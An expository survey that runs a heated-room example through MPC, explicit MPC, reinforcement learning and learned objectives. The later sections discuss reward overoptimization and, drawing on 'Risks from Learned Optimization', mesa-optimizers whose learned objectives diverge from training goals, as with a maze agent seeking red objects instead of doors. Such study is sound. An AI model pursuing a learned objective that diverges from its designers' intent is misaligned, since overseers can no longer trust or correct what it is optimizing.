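So the planner behaves the same as a thermostat that checks the room once an hour and heats if the temperature is below 20.9 °C in the first hour, 24.4 °C in the second and 20.9 °C in the third. Starting from 19 °C, this thermostat also heats for the first two hours and stays off in the third. It stores only these three thresholds, with no prices, model or list of sequences.

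Explicit MPC applies the same idea to heaters and other actuators that can take any setting in a range. Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) showed that, for linear models with constraints, a computer can solve the quadratic program in advance for all starting states and store the result as a table of regions, each with a linear formula. During operation, the controller only has to evaluate this piecewise linear function.

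A one-hour version for the example room is small enough to write out. Suppose the heater can take any setting from 0 to 1, the next temperature must be at least 18 °C, and the cost is

100 (u − 0.5)² + 1.78 (next T − 20)²

The second term is the terminal cost for the weight r = 100, calculated for hourly steps. The complete solution is:

| Temperature now | Heater setting | Constraint that applies |
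|---|---|---|
| 14.2 to 16.3 °C | 3.143 − 0.151 T | next temperature is exactly 18 °C |
| 16.3 to 29.6 °C | 1.540 − 0.052 T | none |
| above 29.6 °C | 0 | heater can't go below off |

The middle row is the linear quadratic regulator, 0.5 + 0.052 × (20 − T). In the top row the controller responds almost three times as strongly to a change in temperature, because it has to reach the floor exactly. The two formulas give the same heater setting where their regions meet, so the setting never jumps. An engineer who found this table in a device might take it for ordinary proportional control with two gains.

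Each region corresponds to one combination of constraints that limit the solution. The room has three constraints (two heater limits and the floor), so eight combinations are possible, but only three have a region. In general, q constraints allow up to 2^q regions. Bemporad (2015), in *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations*, notes that the actual number is much smaller because most combinations never occur, but that it still typically grows exponentially with the number of constraints. His controller for an electric motor has 18 constraints, which allow 262,144 combinations, but it needs only 215 regions, which a laptop computed in about 5 seconds.

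The size is also hard to predict. In their lecture slides *Fixed Complexity Explicit Model Predictive Control*, Jones and Zeilinger changed one weight in a problem with two state variables and one input, and got 11, 39 or 315 regions depending on the weight's value. As a rule of thumb, the method suits problems with one or two inputs, short horizons and up to about ten state variables.

While it runs, an explicit MPC controller estimates the state, finds the region that contains it, looks up the stored numbers and evaluates the formula, according to MathWorks' *Explicit MPC*. Finding the region usually takes most of the computing time. To save memory, a designer can simulate the controller, store only the regions it visits most often and use the formula from the nearest stored region elsewhere. But the controller may then break its constraints in states outside the stored regions.

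Explicit model predictive control is attractive because it runs fast on cheap hardware. *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, an early paper on the method, recommends it for small, fast systems that are too demanding for a simple controller with windup protection. Engineers usually tune an ordinary planner in simulation and then convert it to a table for the final device. This is safe because, as Bemporad points out, the table gives exactly the same commands as solving the quadratic program online.

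### The Neurothermostat

*The Neurothermostat* (Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, 1996) presented a heating controller for a house in Colorado fitted with more than 75 sensors. The controller could switch a gas furnace on or off every ten minutes. At each step it evaluated all 4,096 possible sequences of its next 12 decisions, which covered two hours. It chose the sequence with the lowest expected cost, carried out the first decision and then repeated the search. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier preferred this exhaustive search to a more efficient method that would have required rounding the temperature.

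The controller used a thermal model of the same form as the example room's, and no part of it was learned. Mozer and colleagues calculated the house's thermal resistance and heat capacity from the building's properties. These values imply a time constant of about 5.9 hours and a furnace that could keep the house 48 degrees warmer than the outside.

The learned part predicted whether anyone would be at home. It combined a table, indexed by time of day and whether the house was currently occupied, with a small neural network that took the day of the week and the recent pattern of occupancy as inputs. On artificial schedules, the combination predicted better than either part alone. To limit the calculation, the controller considered only futures in which the occupant came or went at most twice in two hours, which led to the same decisions as considering every possible future.

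The cost combined fuel and discomfort in dollars. Running the furnace cost 71 cents an hour. Discomfort cost nothing when the house was empty or within 1 degree of 22.5 °C, and outside that range its cost grew with the square of the number of degrees beyond it. Mozer and colleagues priced discomfort by estimating how much working time a person would lose in a day in a house 5 degrees too cold, and valuing that time at $28 an hour. If the loss was one hour, the discomfort of a room at 20.5 °C cost its occupant about 5 cents an hour, and if it was three hours, 14 cents.

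They didn't test the controller on the actual furnace. They ran it in a simulation with a constant outdoor temperature of 0 °C, using eight months of occupancy records from the real house, which had a single resident. They trained the predictor on five months at a time and tested the controller on the month after. The mean daily costs were:

| Controller | One hour lost | Three hours lost |
|---|---|---|
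| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| constant 22.5 °C | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| 18 °C when empty, 22.5 °C when occupied | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| 18 °C during usual working hours, 22.5 °C otherwise | $8.12 | $9.74 |

In each column, the Neurothermostat's combined cost of fuel and discomfort was about 10% lower than the best alternative's. This isn't a 10% saving on a gas bill, and Mozer and colleagues point out that anyone who only wanted to save energy could shut off the furnace. The simulated house also matched the controller's thermal model exactly, which removed one of the main difficulties of real buildings.

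The planner had no terminal cost, so it left out any effect of the first decision beyond two hours, although about 70% of the heat added in the first ten minutes would still be in the house by then. Two hours was still long enough for its most useful function, heating the house before someone came home, because at 0 °C outside the furnace would need about 45 minutes to warm the house from 18 °C to the edge of the comfort band.

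Measured savings from a more recent controller of this kind are similar in size. Frison, Gölzhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Predictive Controller for Residential Heat Pumps*, tested one in a single renovated house with radiators during the 2024/25 heating season. Daily electricity use fell by 8 to 11%, and the indoor temperature stayed closer to the target.

Building a model of every house takes engineering time, which is one reason people are interested in learning a controller instead. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a study of residential heating and cooling, found that reinforcement learning reduced this work but made it harder to start the controller safely and keep it robust.

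### Identical commands, different insides

A planner that solves its optimization problem while running is the first controller discussed so far that searches over action sequences. The Neurothermostat simply lists them. A quadratic program solver scores a series of improving plans, and whether that kind of search makes a system an optimizer depends on the definition.

The heater's behavior doesn't show whether its controller searches. The eight-sequence planner and the thermostat with three thresholds behave alike from every starting temperature, if the planner breaks ties by waiting. A quadratic program solver and its table of regions also behave alike. In both pairs, one device compares possible futures and the other stores the results of an earlier comparison. The word "predictive" in a product's name doesn't show that it searches either, since Shell's first controllers also stored their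 solution.

The planner is easier to change than the thermostat. If the heater lost half its strength and a technician corrected the planner's coefficient from 5.44 to 2.72, the planner's next decision would allow for it. Suppose the room is at 21.0 °C at the start of the second hour. An hour of heating now leaves it at 20.8 °C, slightly too cold to get through the third hour without heat, so heating now would mean heating in both hours, at a total cost of 4. The corrected planner waits and heats only in the third hour, which costs 3. The thermostat has no coefficient to correct, so it would go on heating below 24.4 °C until someone repeated the whole calculation and replaced its thresholds.

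This gives an outsider a partial test. If the price in the third hour falls from 3 to 0.5, the planner stops heating in the second hour, while the stored thresholds stay the same because they were calculated for one set of prices. The test would fail if a designer added the price as another column of the table, because the two devices would then agree again. Such experiments can show that a device doesn't respond as a planner would, but no finite number of them can rule out a large enough table.

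The designer still sets the objective in all of these controllers. A utility sets the room's prices, and a person chose the minimum of 18 °C. The Neurothermostat learned when its occupant was likely to be at home, which affected when discomfort counted, but Mozer and colleagues wrote the formula for discomfort and put a price on it. Refinery engineers had to balance missed setpoints, broken limits, valve wear and economic targets in one function, and found it hard to choose consistent weights. Some therefore stopped trying to express everything in one number. Their controllers first brought the outputs as close as possible to their targets, then used any remaining freedom to move the inputs towards their cheapest settings.

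## Reinforcement learning and learned objectives

For model predictive control, an engineer must supply a model of the plant and a cost function. In reinforcement learning, the controller instead receives a numerical score, called the reward, for what actually happens, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Control engineers usually use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

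### A thermostat that learns by trial and error

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within 2 °F of a 70 °F target, and 0 otherwise. The policy, which is the rule that picks an action for each temperature, is random at first, so the temperature swings wildly. Heating a cold room and turning the heater off in a warm one earn more reward, so over many attempts the policy becomes sensible, though not necessarily the best possible.

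The immediate reward isn't enough to choose an action by, because heat added now also affects the next few hours. Most methods therefore estimate a value function from experience, whereas an engineer derives the linear quadratic regulator's value function, Px², from a model. An action-value function, usually written Q, gives the total future reward or cost of taking a particular action now and acting well afterwards. Designers often discount later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.99 for each step of delay.

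### Q-learning

Q-learning stores an estimate of Q for every state and action, and corrects one of them after each step:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (cost + γ × lowest estimate for the next state − old estimate)

Here α sets how far each experience moves the estimate and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the controller in the three-hour heating problem, with prices of 1, 1 and 3 and a floor of 18 °C, has no equation for the room and no list of prices. After each hour it receives the temperature and that hour's cost, which includes a penalty of 10 if the room is below 18 °C. All its estimates start at zero. Nothing in this room is random, so α can be 1, and γ can be 1 because the problem ends after three hours. The controller takes the action with the lowest estimate and leaves the heater off if there is a tie. Every day starts at 19 °C.

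| Day | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | 30 |
| 2 | on | off | off | 11 |
| 3 | on | off | on | 4 |
| 4 | on | off | on | 4 |
| 5 and later | on | on | off | 2 |

On day 2 the room reaches the third hour at 18.8 °C, and leaving the heater off then has a cost of 10. On day 3 the learner heats in that hour instead, at a cost of 3. On day 4 it includes that 3 in its estimate for leaving the heater off in the second hour. Its estimate for heating in the second hour is still zero, so it tries that on day 5, and the room then needs no heat in the expensive third hour. The planner found this same schedule before the first hour by comparing eight sequences, while the learner let the room cool to 12.7 °C before finding it.

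The controller tried new actions because the initial estimates of zero made them look cheap. Once it has settled on a schedule, it stops trying others. If the price in the third hour then fell from 3 to 0.5, the cheapest schedule would be on-off-on, at a cost of 1.5, but the controller would never encounter the new price because it no longer heats in that hour. The usual remedy is to take a random action a small fraction of the time. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, cite a proof by Watkins that the estimates converge to the true values if the controller keeps trying all actions in all states.

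A table works only for a small number of states. For larger problems, engineers replace it with a neural network trained to shrink the difference in brackets in the update rule.

### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Suppose the room is at 21.9 °C at the start of the second hour and the policy heats with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ = 0. If the controller acts well in the third hour, the total cost is 1 if it heats in the second hour and 3 if it doesn't, so the average is 2.

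After each attempt, the method changes θ by the average cost minus that attempt's cost, times the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. That slope is 0.5 for heating and −0.5 for not heating. The change is (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5 if the heater ran and (2 − 3) × (−0.5) = 0.5 if it didn't. Either way, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of heating to 62%.

In practice, a learned value function called the critic usually provides the average, and the policy is called the actor. Actor-critic methods can also choose settings on a continuous scale. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), for example, the slope of the critic's estimate shows whether a slightly higher heater setting would have been better. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, which encourages exploration.

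### Direct adaptive optimal control

Sutton, Barto and Williams wrote for control engineers and placed reinforcement learning among the methods those engineers already used. Most adaptive controllers follow a reference, such as a setpoint or a desired path, but sometimes finding the path is the hard part. An engineer may not be able to specify how each limb of a two-legged robot should move, but can specify that the robot should move forward, keep its balance and avoid damage. This is an optimal control problem, and adaptive methods for such problems had received relatively little attention at the time.

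Nearly all existing methods were indirect, like the self-tuning regulator. Q-learning is direct, because it never estimates how many degrees an hour of heating adds. Sutton and colleagues argued for direct methods mainly because they require less computation. Calculating a controller from a model takes little computation for linear tracking problems, so the distinction matters little there, but it takes a great deal for nonlinear optimal control. They also acknowledged that a Q-table's memory grows with the number of states and actions, and that nobody knew whether the proof of convergence extended to neural networks.

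Direct methods need a lot of experience instead. In their survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) report that training usually takes a very large number of samples, even for small problems. Engineers therefore often train in a simulator, which is itself a model, so the term "model-free" is a little misleading. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) define a model-free method as one that optimizes the policy without directly learning the plant's dynamics, and a model-based method as one that estimates them explicitly. A model-free method can still rely on a simulator that engineers wrote. Recht also calls PID loops model-free, which engineers can tune without a model.

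### What is left after training

The description of reinforcement learning as adaptive control fits a controller that keeps learning. Engineers usually stop the learning before they install the controller, which leaves a fixed policy that maps observations to actions. In the heating problem above, the policy is a table that gives "on" or "off" for each hour and temperature, and it would stay the same even if the heater lost half its power.

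A neural network policy is a longer formula of the same kind. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to run a heat pump. It takes in 27 numbers, such as the distance to the comfort limits and the weather forecast, and always uses 72,704 multiplications and additions to calculate one heater setting. The calculation doesn't use the reward. Nobody built a model or a search into the network, but that doesn't rule out training producing one.

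A controller that keeps its Q-table is slightly different, because it compares two stored estimates, one for each action, before it acts. But it doesn't work out what would follow either action, so it doesn't search over action sequences. Replacing the table with the list of "on" and "off" entries would leave the heater's behaviour unchanged.

Engineers can turn a planner into a fixed map by training a network to copy its commands. Reiter and colleagues list many projects that did this, mostly because the planner's solver was too slow. Like the tables of explicit MPC, such a network approximates the results of a search without running one.

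### Learned policies that switch on and off

Policies for robots and other machines can usually choose any setting in a range, but practitioners have noticed that trained policies often use only the two extremes. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary policies with policies that could choose only the minimum or maximum of each action, using four reinforcement learning algorithms and a standard set of simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The restricted policies generally did about as well.

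The ordinary policies also tended to end up at the extremes, most clearly on the tasks with a walker, a four-legged robot and a finger that spins an object. To separate the final behaviour from the effects of exploration, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to imitate finished ones. The new policies limited to two settings did surprisingly well on every task except the humanoid one.

The explanation comes from optimal control. Suppose the effect of an action is proportional to its size and the reward depends only on the state. At any moment, more action then either helps or hurts across the whole range, so the best setting is at one end. This is why the cart in the shortest-time problem used only full thrust and full braking. If the reward includes a penalty proportional to the size of the action, the best policy uses full power in either direction or none. If the penalty grows with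 the square of the action, intermediate settings are generally best.

There is an exception when a little more action makes no difference. If the example room's reward depends only on the distance from 20 °C, the best policy heats a cold room at full power and then holds exactly half power. An on-off policy can only approximate this by switching rapidly. In the experiments, policies limited to two settings also lost reward when they had to hold a balanced pole still and the task penalized large actions. Action penalties can discourage switching and reduce wear on real hardware, but Seyde and colleagues found that these penalties also made ordinary policies explore less.

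### Four meanings of "learned objective"

People use the term "learned objective" for several things that training can produce:

| What training produces | What people still supply | When it affects the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | the reward | in training, and at run time if the controller compares stored values |
| Reward model | comparisons or examples | usually only in training |
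| Terminal cost | the cost of each step in the plan | at run time, in every plan |
| Tuned planning cost | the true cost | at run time, in every plan |

**Value functions.** In the Q-learning example, a utility set the prices and a designer set the penalty. Training added only estimates of the total cost that would result. Because these estimates are learned scores that select actions, they technically pass the test for a learned objective. If they are exact, however, they follow entirely from the written costs and the physics of the room, so they act as a separate objective only when they are wrong. On days 3 and 4, the controller left the heater off in the second hour because its estimates didn't yet include the 3 units of cost it would incur later.

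The reward a designer writes may itself be a poor statement of what people want. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a video app that rewards its algorithm for the time users spend watching, although users presumably want something else from the app. Because the designer's mistake is in the reward, even a perfect value function would reproduce it.

**Reward models.** It can be easier to compare two outcomes than to write a formula for them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to replace hand-written rewards with models learned from people's preferences. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

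1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose the occupant of the example room prefers an evening at 21 °C to one at 20 °C three times out of four. The reward model's scores for the two evenings then differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the reward model is linear in temperature, it adds another 1.1 for every further degree, and a policy trained to earn a high score would run the heater at full power until the room approached 35 °C. The textbook calls this kind of failure reward overoptimization. A common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy.

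A learned reward model serves as the objective during training, but the finished policy normally runs without it. If a planner used the reward model to score action sequences, the device itself would have a learned objective.

**Terminal costs.** A planner can learn its terminal cost from experience. After each real step, it moves its estimate for the old state towards the cost of that step plus its estimate for the new state. Reiter and colleagues caution that when the planner being trained also generates the data, it isn't clear in general what these estimates converge to.

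In the three-hour example, suppose the planner has learned a value, in cost units, for each kelvin of room temperature at the end of the plan. Heating in the third hour costs 3 units and leaves the room 5.44 kelvin warmer. If the learned value exceeds 3/5.44, or about 0.55, the planner also heats during that expensive hour. The room then ends at 26.2 °C instead of 20.8 °C, and the bill is 5 units instead of 2.

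Whether that is a mistake depends on the fourth hour. A kelvin left over at the end of the third hour shrinks to 0.819 kelvin an hour later. If the room needs heat then, this saves about 0.15 hours of full heating, which is worth 0.15 units at a price of 1. The kelvin would be worth 0.55 units only at a price of about 3.7. A value learned when prices were very high would make the planner overheat the room in ordinary weeks, even if its model and written costs were correct.

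**Planning costs tuned by reinforcement learning.** Reinforcement learning can also use a planner as its policy. Training then adjusts the planner's cost weights, limits, model parameters or other numbers inside it to reduce the cost that the real plant incurs.

Consider again the heater that has lost a fifth of its power. Suppose a planner looks one hour ahead and minimizes the squared distance of the predicted temperature from 20 °C, but its model still has the coefficient 5.44 instead of 4.35. Like the controller with a fixed b, it warms a room at 19 °C only to 19.29 °C. An engineer could correct the coefficient, or leave the model alone and change the cost to

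(predicted T − 1.09 u − 20)²

where 1.09 is the difference between the two coefficients. The planner now chooses 0.81, the model wrongly forecasts 20.9 °C, and the room reaches 20 °C. The same cost gives the right setting from any other temperature, as long as the heater stays within its limits.

Q-learning can find this correction if the cost contains an adjustable number θ in place of 1.09. Suppose θ starts at zero and the planner tries a setting of 0.75 as an experiment. It predicts 20.55 °C and a cost of 0.30, but the room reaches 19.73 °C, which gives a cost of 0.07. The update raises θ to lower the predicted cost of that setting. With a step size of 1, θ becomes 0.19. Further experiments move it towards 1.09.

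Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, studied planners that minimize a general cost, such as money or energy. They showed that, under certain conditions, changing the costs at each step and at the end of the plan can make a planner optimal even when its model is wrong. They also noted that fitting the model to data doesn't necessarily give the best policy and can even be counterproductive.

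When disturbances are random, a less accurate model can give better control. Suppose a room must stay at 18 °C or above, and each hour it ends up half a degree warmer or colder than expected, with equal chances. The most accurate single forecast is the expected temperature, but a planner that relies on it will aim for exactly 18 °C to save money and will break the limit half the time. A model that always forecasts half a degree too cold is less accurate, but it makes the planner keep the room within the limit. Keeping the accurate forecast and raising the planner's floor to 18.5 °C has the same effect.

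A tuned planner's cost may therefore rightly differ from the true cost. Someone who read the formula with 1.09 in it and trusted the model would wrongly conclude that the device was meant to keep the room warmer than 20 °C. The error in the cost cancels the error in the model, so neither makes sense alone. Reiter and colleagues warn that this kind of tuning can make a planner less safe and harder to explain and adapt. If a technician later corrected the heater coefficient without resetting the cost, the room would become too warm.

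### Planners with learned world models

A controller can also learn its model, often called a world model. In 1990, Sutton proposed an architecture called Dyna, which learns a model while it runs and uses it to generate hypothetical experience. It applies the same learning rule to real and hypothetical experience. Sutton noted that the underlying method considers only single actions, so Dyna uses its learned model without searching over action sequences.

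MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and many Atari video games. It searched ahead using a model that it had learned from play, without a built-in simulator of the rules. For each sequence of moves in the search, the model predicted the reward, the likely next moves and the value of the resulting position, but it did not have to predict the board itself. MuZero therefore only partly meets the criterion of an explicit model, since one can read out how good a sequence should be but not necessarily what the game would look like. The designers still specified the rewards, such as winning.

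Some controllers learn a world model but don't search at run time. DreamerV2, one of the algorithms that Seyde and colleagues tested, learns a model from images and uses it to train a policy, which then chooses the actions by itself.

In building control, researchers have mostly put the learned model into an ordinary receding-horizon planner. *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control Algorithms in Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST)* (2023) compared several neural network models in such a planner, using BOPTEST, a public collection of detailed building simulations for testing different controllers under the same conditions. A recurrent network controlled a single-zone building best but did poorly with several zones, where a simpler network was best.

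*ThermoForce* (2026) splits its forecast into the temperature without heating, 0.819 T + 0.906 in the example room, and the effect of the heater, 5.44 u. The split makes sense because heaters run most when rooms are cold, so a forecaster trained only on ordinary records could easily misjudge what heating does. In three two-week tests on a simulated heat pump, the planner used 4 to 9% less energy than the building's standard controller and reduced discomfort by 33 to 84%. On energy it was only competitive with a planner that used the same heating part and a simpler forecast for the rest, so most of the saving may not depend on the elaborate forecaster.

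*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* also measured energy savings in an occupied house, using reinforcement learning with a learned model. Liebeskind and colleagues report that MPC cut energy use by 18.1% and reinforcement learning by 20.9%, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the trial doesn't show which was better.

### Simple feedback, planning and learning in one building

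Liebeskind and colleagues ran a PI controller, MPC and reinforcement learning on the same BOPTEST building, a 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump and floor heating. The controller set the heat pump's power every 15 minutes. The temperature had to stay within a comfort range that was narrower when the family was at home. Discomfort is the number of degrees outside the range, added up over time, so one hour at one degree outside the range counts as 1 K h.

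They used two versions of the task. In the "soft" version, the cost was energy plus a weight times discomfort. In the "hard" version, the comfort range was a strict limit. Even the hard version couldn't prevent all discomfort, because the house could start outside the range and had no cooling. The table gives averages over three two-week tests, and the soft versions use a weight of 2, the highest on the main scale:

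| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (K h) | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 2.50 | 59.1 | not reported |
| MPC, soft | 2.16 | 6.5 | 4.0 s |
| SAC, soft | 2.11 | 13.1 | 0.00002 s |
| DDPG, soft | 2.13 | 14.3 | 0.00002 s |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 | 4.3 s |
| SAC, hard | 2.81 | 7.5 | 0.00002 s |
| DDPG, hard | 2.76 | 12.7 | 0.00002 s |

The soft planner and the two soft learners used about 15% less energy than the PI controller, with much less discomfort. But the PI controller had no forecast of when the comfort range would change. About half of its discomfort came in the two hours after a change, and a controller with the forecast could have heated in advance. This part of the gap reflects the lack of a forecast as much as the lack of search or learning.

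MPC caused about half as much discomfort as the learned policies for nearly the same energy. It also had more information, including exact forecasts of the heat from people and appliances and a model fitted to the same simulator. Over a range of weights, MPC generally offered the better trade-off in the two cold tests, and SAC did in the mildest one.

The learners needed less computation than the planner at run time but more beforehand. A trained policy ran more than 100,000 times as fast as the planner, though both finished well within the 15-minute interval. Each learner trained for 1.2 million simulated steps, or about 34 years of heating. This took around 10 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, not counting the many trial runs used to choose training settings. Fitting the planner's model to two weeks of data took about 16 seconds.

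The choice of cost function mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With a discomfort weight of 2, the energy use of the three soft controllers differed by at most 2%, while switching from the soft to the hard version raised it by 7% for MPC and about 30% for the learners. With very low weights, the lowest-cost policy was to leave the heating off, which caused 2,390 K h of discomfort. In the hard version, training adjusted the learners' discomfort weight automatically, so the weight was partly learned. It rose to the designers' upper limit of 100 in every run, so that limit largely determined the result.

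Designers often choose such weights informally. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review that found 68 different reward structures in 79 studies of reinforcement learning for heating and cooling, with weights chosen by trial and error.

Other comparisons favour MPC more clearly. In *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), also based on BOPTEST, reinforcement learning had a significantly higher electricity cost than MPC and caused 24 K h of discomfort. Values above about 7 K h may begin to bother occupants. A combination of the two methods had about the same electricity cost as MPC. So did TreeC, which uses an automated search at design time to produce a decision tree. The finished controller only follows its branches. However, the planners in this study had perfect forecasts, which aren't available in real houses.

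Reiter and colleagues found a similar pattern across applications from power systems to robots. When the model was known, most studies reported that MPC did better, by less than 4% in two cases and 16% in another. Most studies reporting that reinforcement learning did better involved plants that were hard to model, and those studies hadn't tried the versions of MPC designed for uncertain models. Drone racing was another exception, where reinforcement learning did better than MPC in flights with real drones.

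## Definitions that require internal search, and evidence of search in trained networks

The commands of a trained heat-pump policy don't show whether it uses something like a stored rule or something like a search through possible plans. Under the definition Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019, the policy is an optimizer only if it searches.

### The definition of 2019

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it meets four conditions:

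1. It has a space of options, such as possible outputs, plans or policies.
2. It searches through that space internally.
3. The search looks for options with high scores.
4. The scores come from an objective function that the system explicitly represents.

The eight-sequence planner for the example room meets all four. Its options are the on-off schedules for the next three hours. It scores each schedule using stored prices and a minimum temperature before sending the heater a command. A thermostat stores a target but has no options to score.

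The definition separates a system's purpose from its goal. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, but its designer did all the searching, so the cap has no goal of its own. The same is true of a heater that an engineer locked at half power.

When a training process produces a system that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the trained system a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The base objective is the score training uses, such as the expected total reward. The mesa-objective is the score the trained system uses when it searches, and no programmer specifies it.

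In their example of how the two objectives can differ, a program learns to find its way through mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so the objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a program that had learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

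"Risks from Learned Optimization" also distinguishes a mesa-objective from a behavioural objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue to an outside observer. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a brick, because an observer can always assign a score of 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to anything else. Likewise, the cost (w + kx)² only restates what a proportional controller does.

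### The series of controllers under this definition

| Controller | Options it compares while running | Score | Optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat or PID loop | none | none, only a setpoint | no |
| Linear quadratic regulator | none | none, since only the designer used the cost | no |
| Adaptive, with recursive least squares | none | prediction error, already worked into a formula | no, on a strict reading |
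| Adaptive, with several stored models | the models | prediction error | yes, for choosing a model |
| Extremum seeking | settings of the real plant | measured result | no, because the search isn't internal |
| Model predictive control (MPC) with a solver | action sequences | written cost | yes |
| Explicit MPC | none | none | no |
| MPC tuned by reinforcement learning | action sequences | partly learned cost | yes, by design |
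| Frozen neural network policy | unknown without looking inside | unknown | only if it searches inside |

Ordinary MPC is the clearest optimizer in the series, but it isn't a mesa-optimizer, because engineers wrote both its search and its objective.

**Estimating parameters.** Hubinger and colleagues count machine learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search for parameters that score well. Adaptive controllers also look for good parameters. The controller that picks one of three stored models fits the definition because it searches a set of options using an explicit score, even though it never compares two heater settings. Recursive least squares doesn't fit because it never calculates the error of an alternative estimate.

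**Closed-form solutions.** In the one-hour heating problem, the cost is 100(u − 0.5)² + 1.78(next T − 20)², and the room starts at 19 °C. A controller could score 101 heater settings from 0 to 1 and pick the best, 0.55. It could also start at 0.5 and repeatedly move against the slope of the cost. With a step of 0.002 times the slope, the setting goes to 0.531, 0.544 and 0.549 as it approaches 0.552. Or it could put 19 into the formula 1.540 − 0.052 T and get 0.552 immediately.

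Only the formula involves no search. But if the designer raises the step to 0.00327 times the slope, the slope method reaches the exact answer in one move from any starting point, and its arithmetic is a longer way of writing the formula. So even this small problem has no sharp boundary between searching and calculating. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a given trained system is one.

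**Explicit MPC.** If an optimizer is defined by its internal structure, a controller stops being one when an engineer replaces its solver with a table of the solver's answers, even though all its commands stay the same. The controller still searches the table, but for the region that contains the current temperature, not for a region with a high score.

**Planners tuned by reinforcement learning.** TreeQN is a Q-learning system that searches a tree of predicted states while it calculates its estimates. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call it an optimizer by design, because training sets its parameters but its designers built in the search. A planner tuned by reinforcement learning is similar. For the worn heater, training added the term 1.09 u to the planner's cost, but the designer wrote the search. Read literally, the definition of a mesa-optimizer might include such a planner, since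 it is an optimizer produced by training. The footnote suggests that Hubinger and colleagues would rather keep the word for systems in which training also produced the search.

The tuned planner still shares one worrying feature with mesa-optimizers, which is that nobody chose the number 1.09.

**Q-tables.** Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer. They evidently don't count choosing between a Q-table's estimates for "on" and "off" as search, though a very literal reader could call it a search through two options.

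### When training might produce search

Hubinger and colleagues also ask when a base optimizer would benefit from producing a system that searches. They measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining options. Picking one of eight heating schedules, for example, takes 3 bits.

Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the system will face N situations that each need a completely different policy. If the trained system does x bits of search at run time, training has to spend f(x) bits on making that search possible. The total for each situation is

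(P − f(x)) / N + x

With P = 1,000 and a cost of 100 training bits for each bit of run-time search, the totals are:

| Number of situations | No search at run time | 3 bits of search at run time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 bits | 73 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 3.7 bits |

When a system will face only a few situations, it is better to work out a good rule for each one during training. When there are many, training can't cover them all, but a system that searches can handle each one as it comes up. In this example, search becomes the better choice at 100 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that makes many questionable simplifying assumptions.

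Several other conditions affect whether a network learns to search or stores rules. Training methods that favour short programs may favour search, because one general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of turns for a single long maze. Methods that penalize running time should favour stored rules. A network with memory can spread a search over several steps. Some tasks don't need search at all, such as tic-tac-toe, which simple rules can play perfectly. The three-hour heating problem doesn't need it either, because three temperature thresholds solve it.

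### Coherent behaviour without search

Hubinger and colleagues define optimizers this way because they worry about systems that consistently push the world in an unsafe direction. They assume that a system that searches will have coherent objectives. In another footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

Explicit MPC keeps a room above its minimum temperature as reliably as the solver it was derived from, so a device can behave coherently without searching. The planner that looks only one minute ahead does search, but it lets the chemical reactor overheat, so an observer would be unlikely to guess that its cost penalizes deviations from the right temperature.

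### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 definition, argues that people use "optimization" for two different things and that the definition covers only one of them.

In selection, a process can try any option and find out how good it is, as a program does when it trains a neural network. Trying one option doesn't change the value of the others, and only the final choice matters. In control, a system takes a single path through the world, and every action has real consequences and affects which actions are possible later.

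On this view, a guided missile that steers by formulas has no goal in the sense of the 2019 definition, even if it represents an objective. A chess program is a controller, because each move it plays affects the game. But it chooses its moves by selection, since it can consider thousands of moves and discard them without affecting the game. Model predictive control also runs a search inside a controller.

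The essay also discusses a gambler who faces several slot machines and has to find out which pays best. The options stay the same, as in selection, but every try wins or loses real money, so the author counts this as control. By the same reasoning, extremum seeking is also control.

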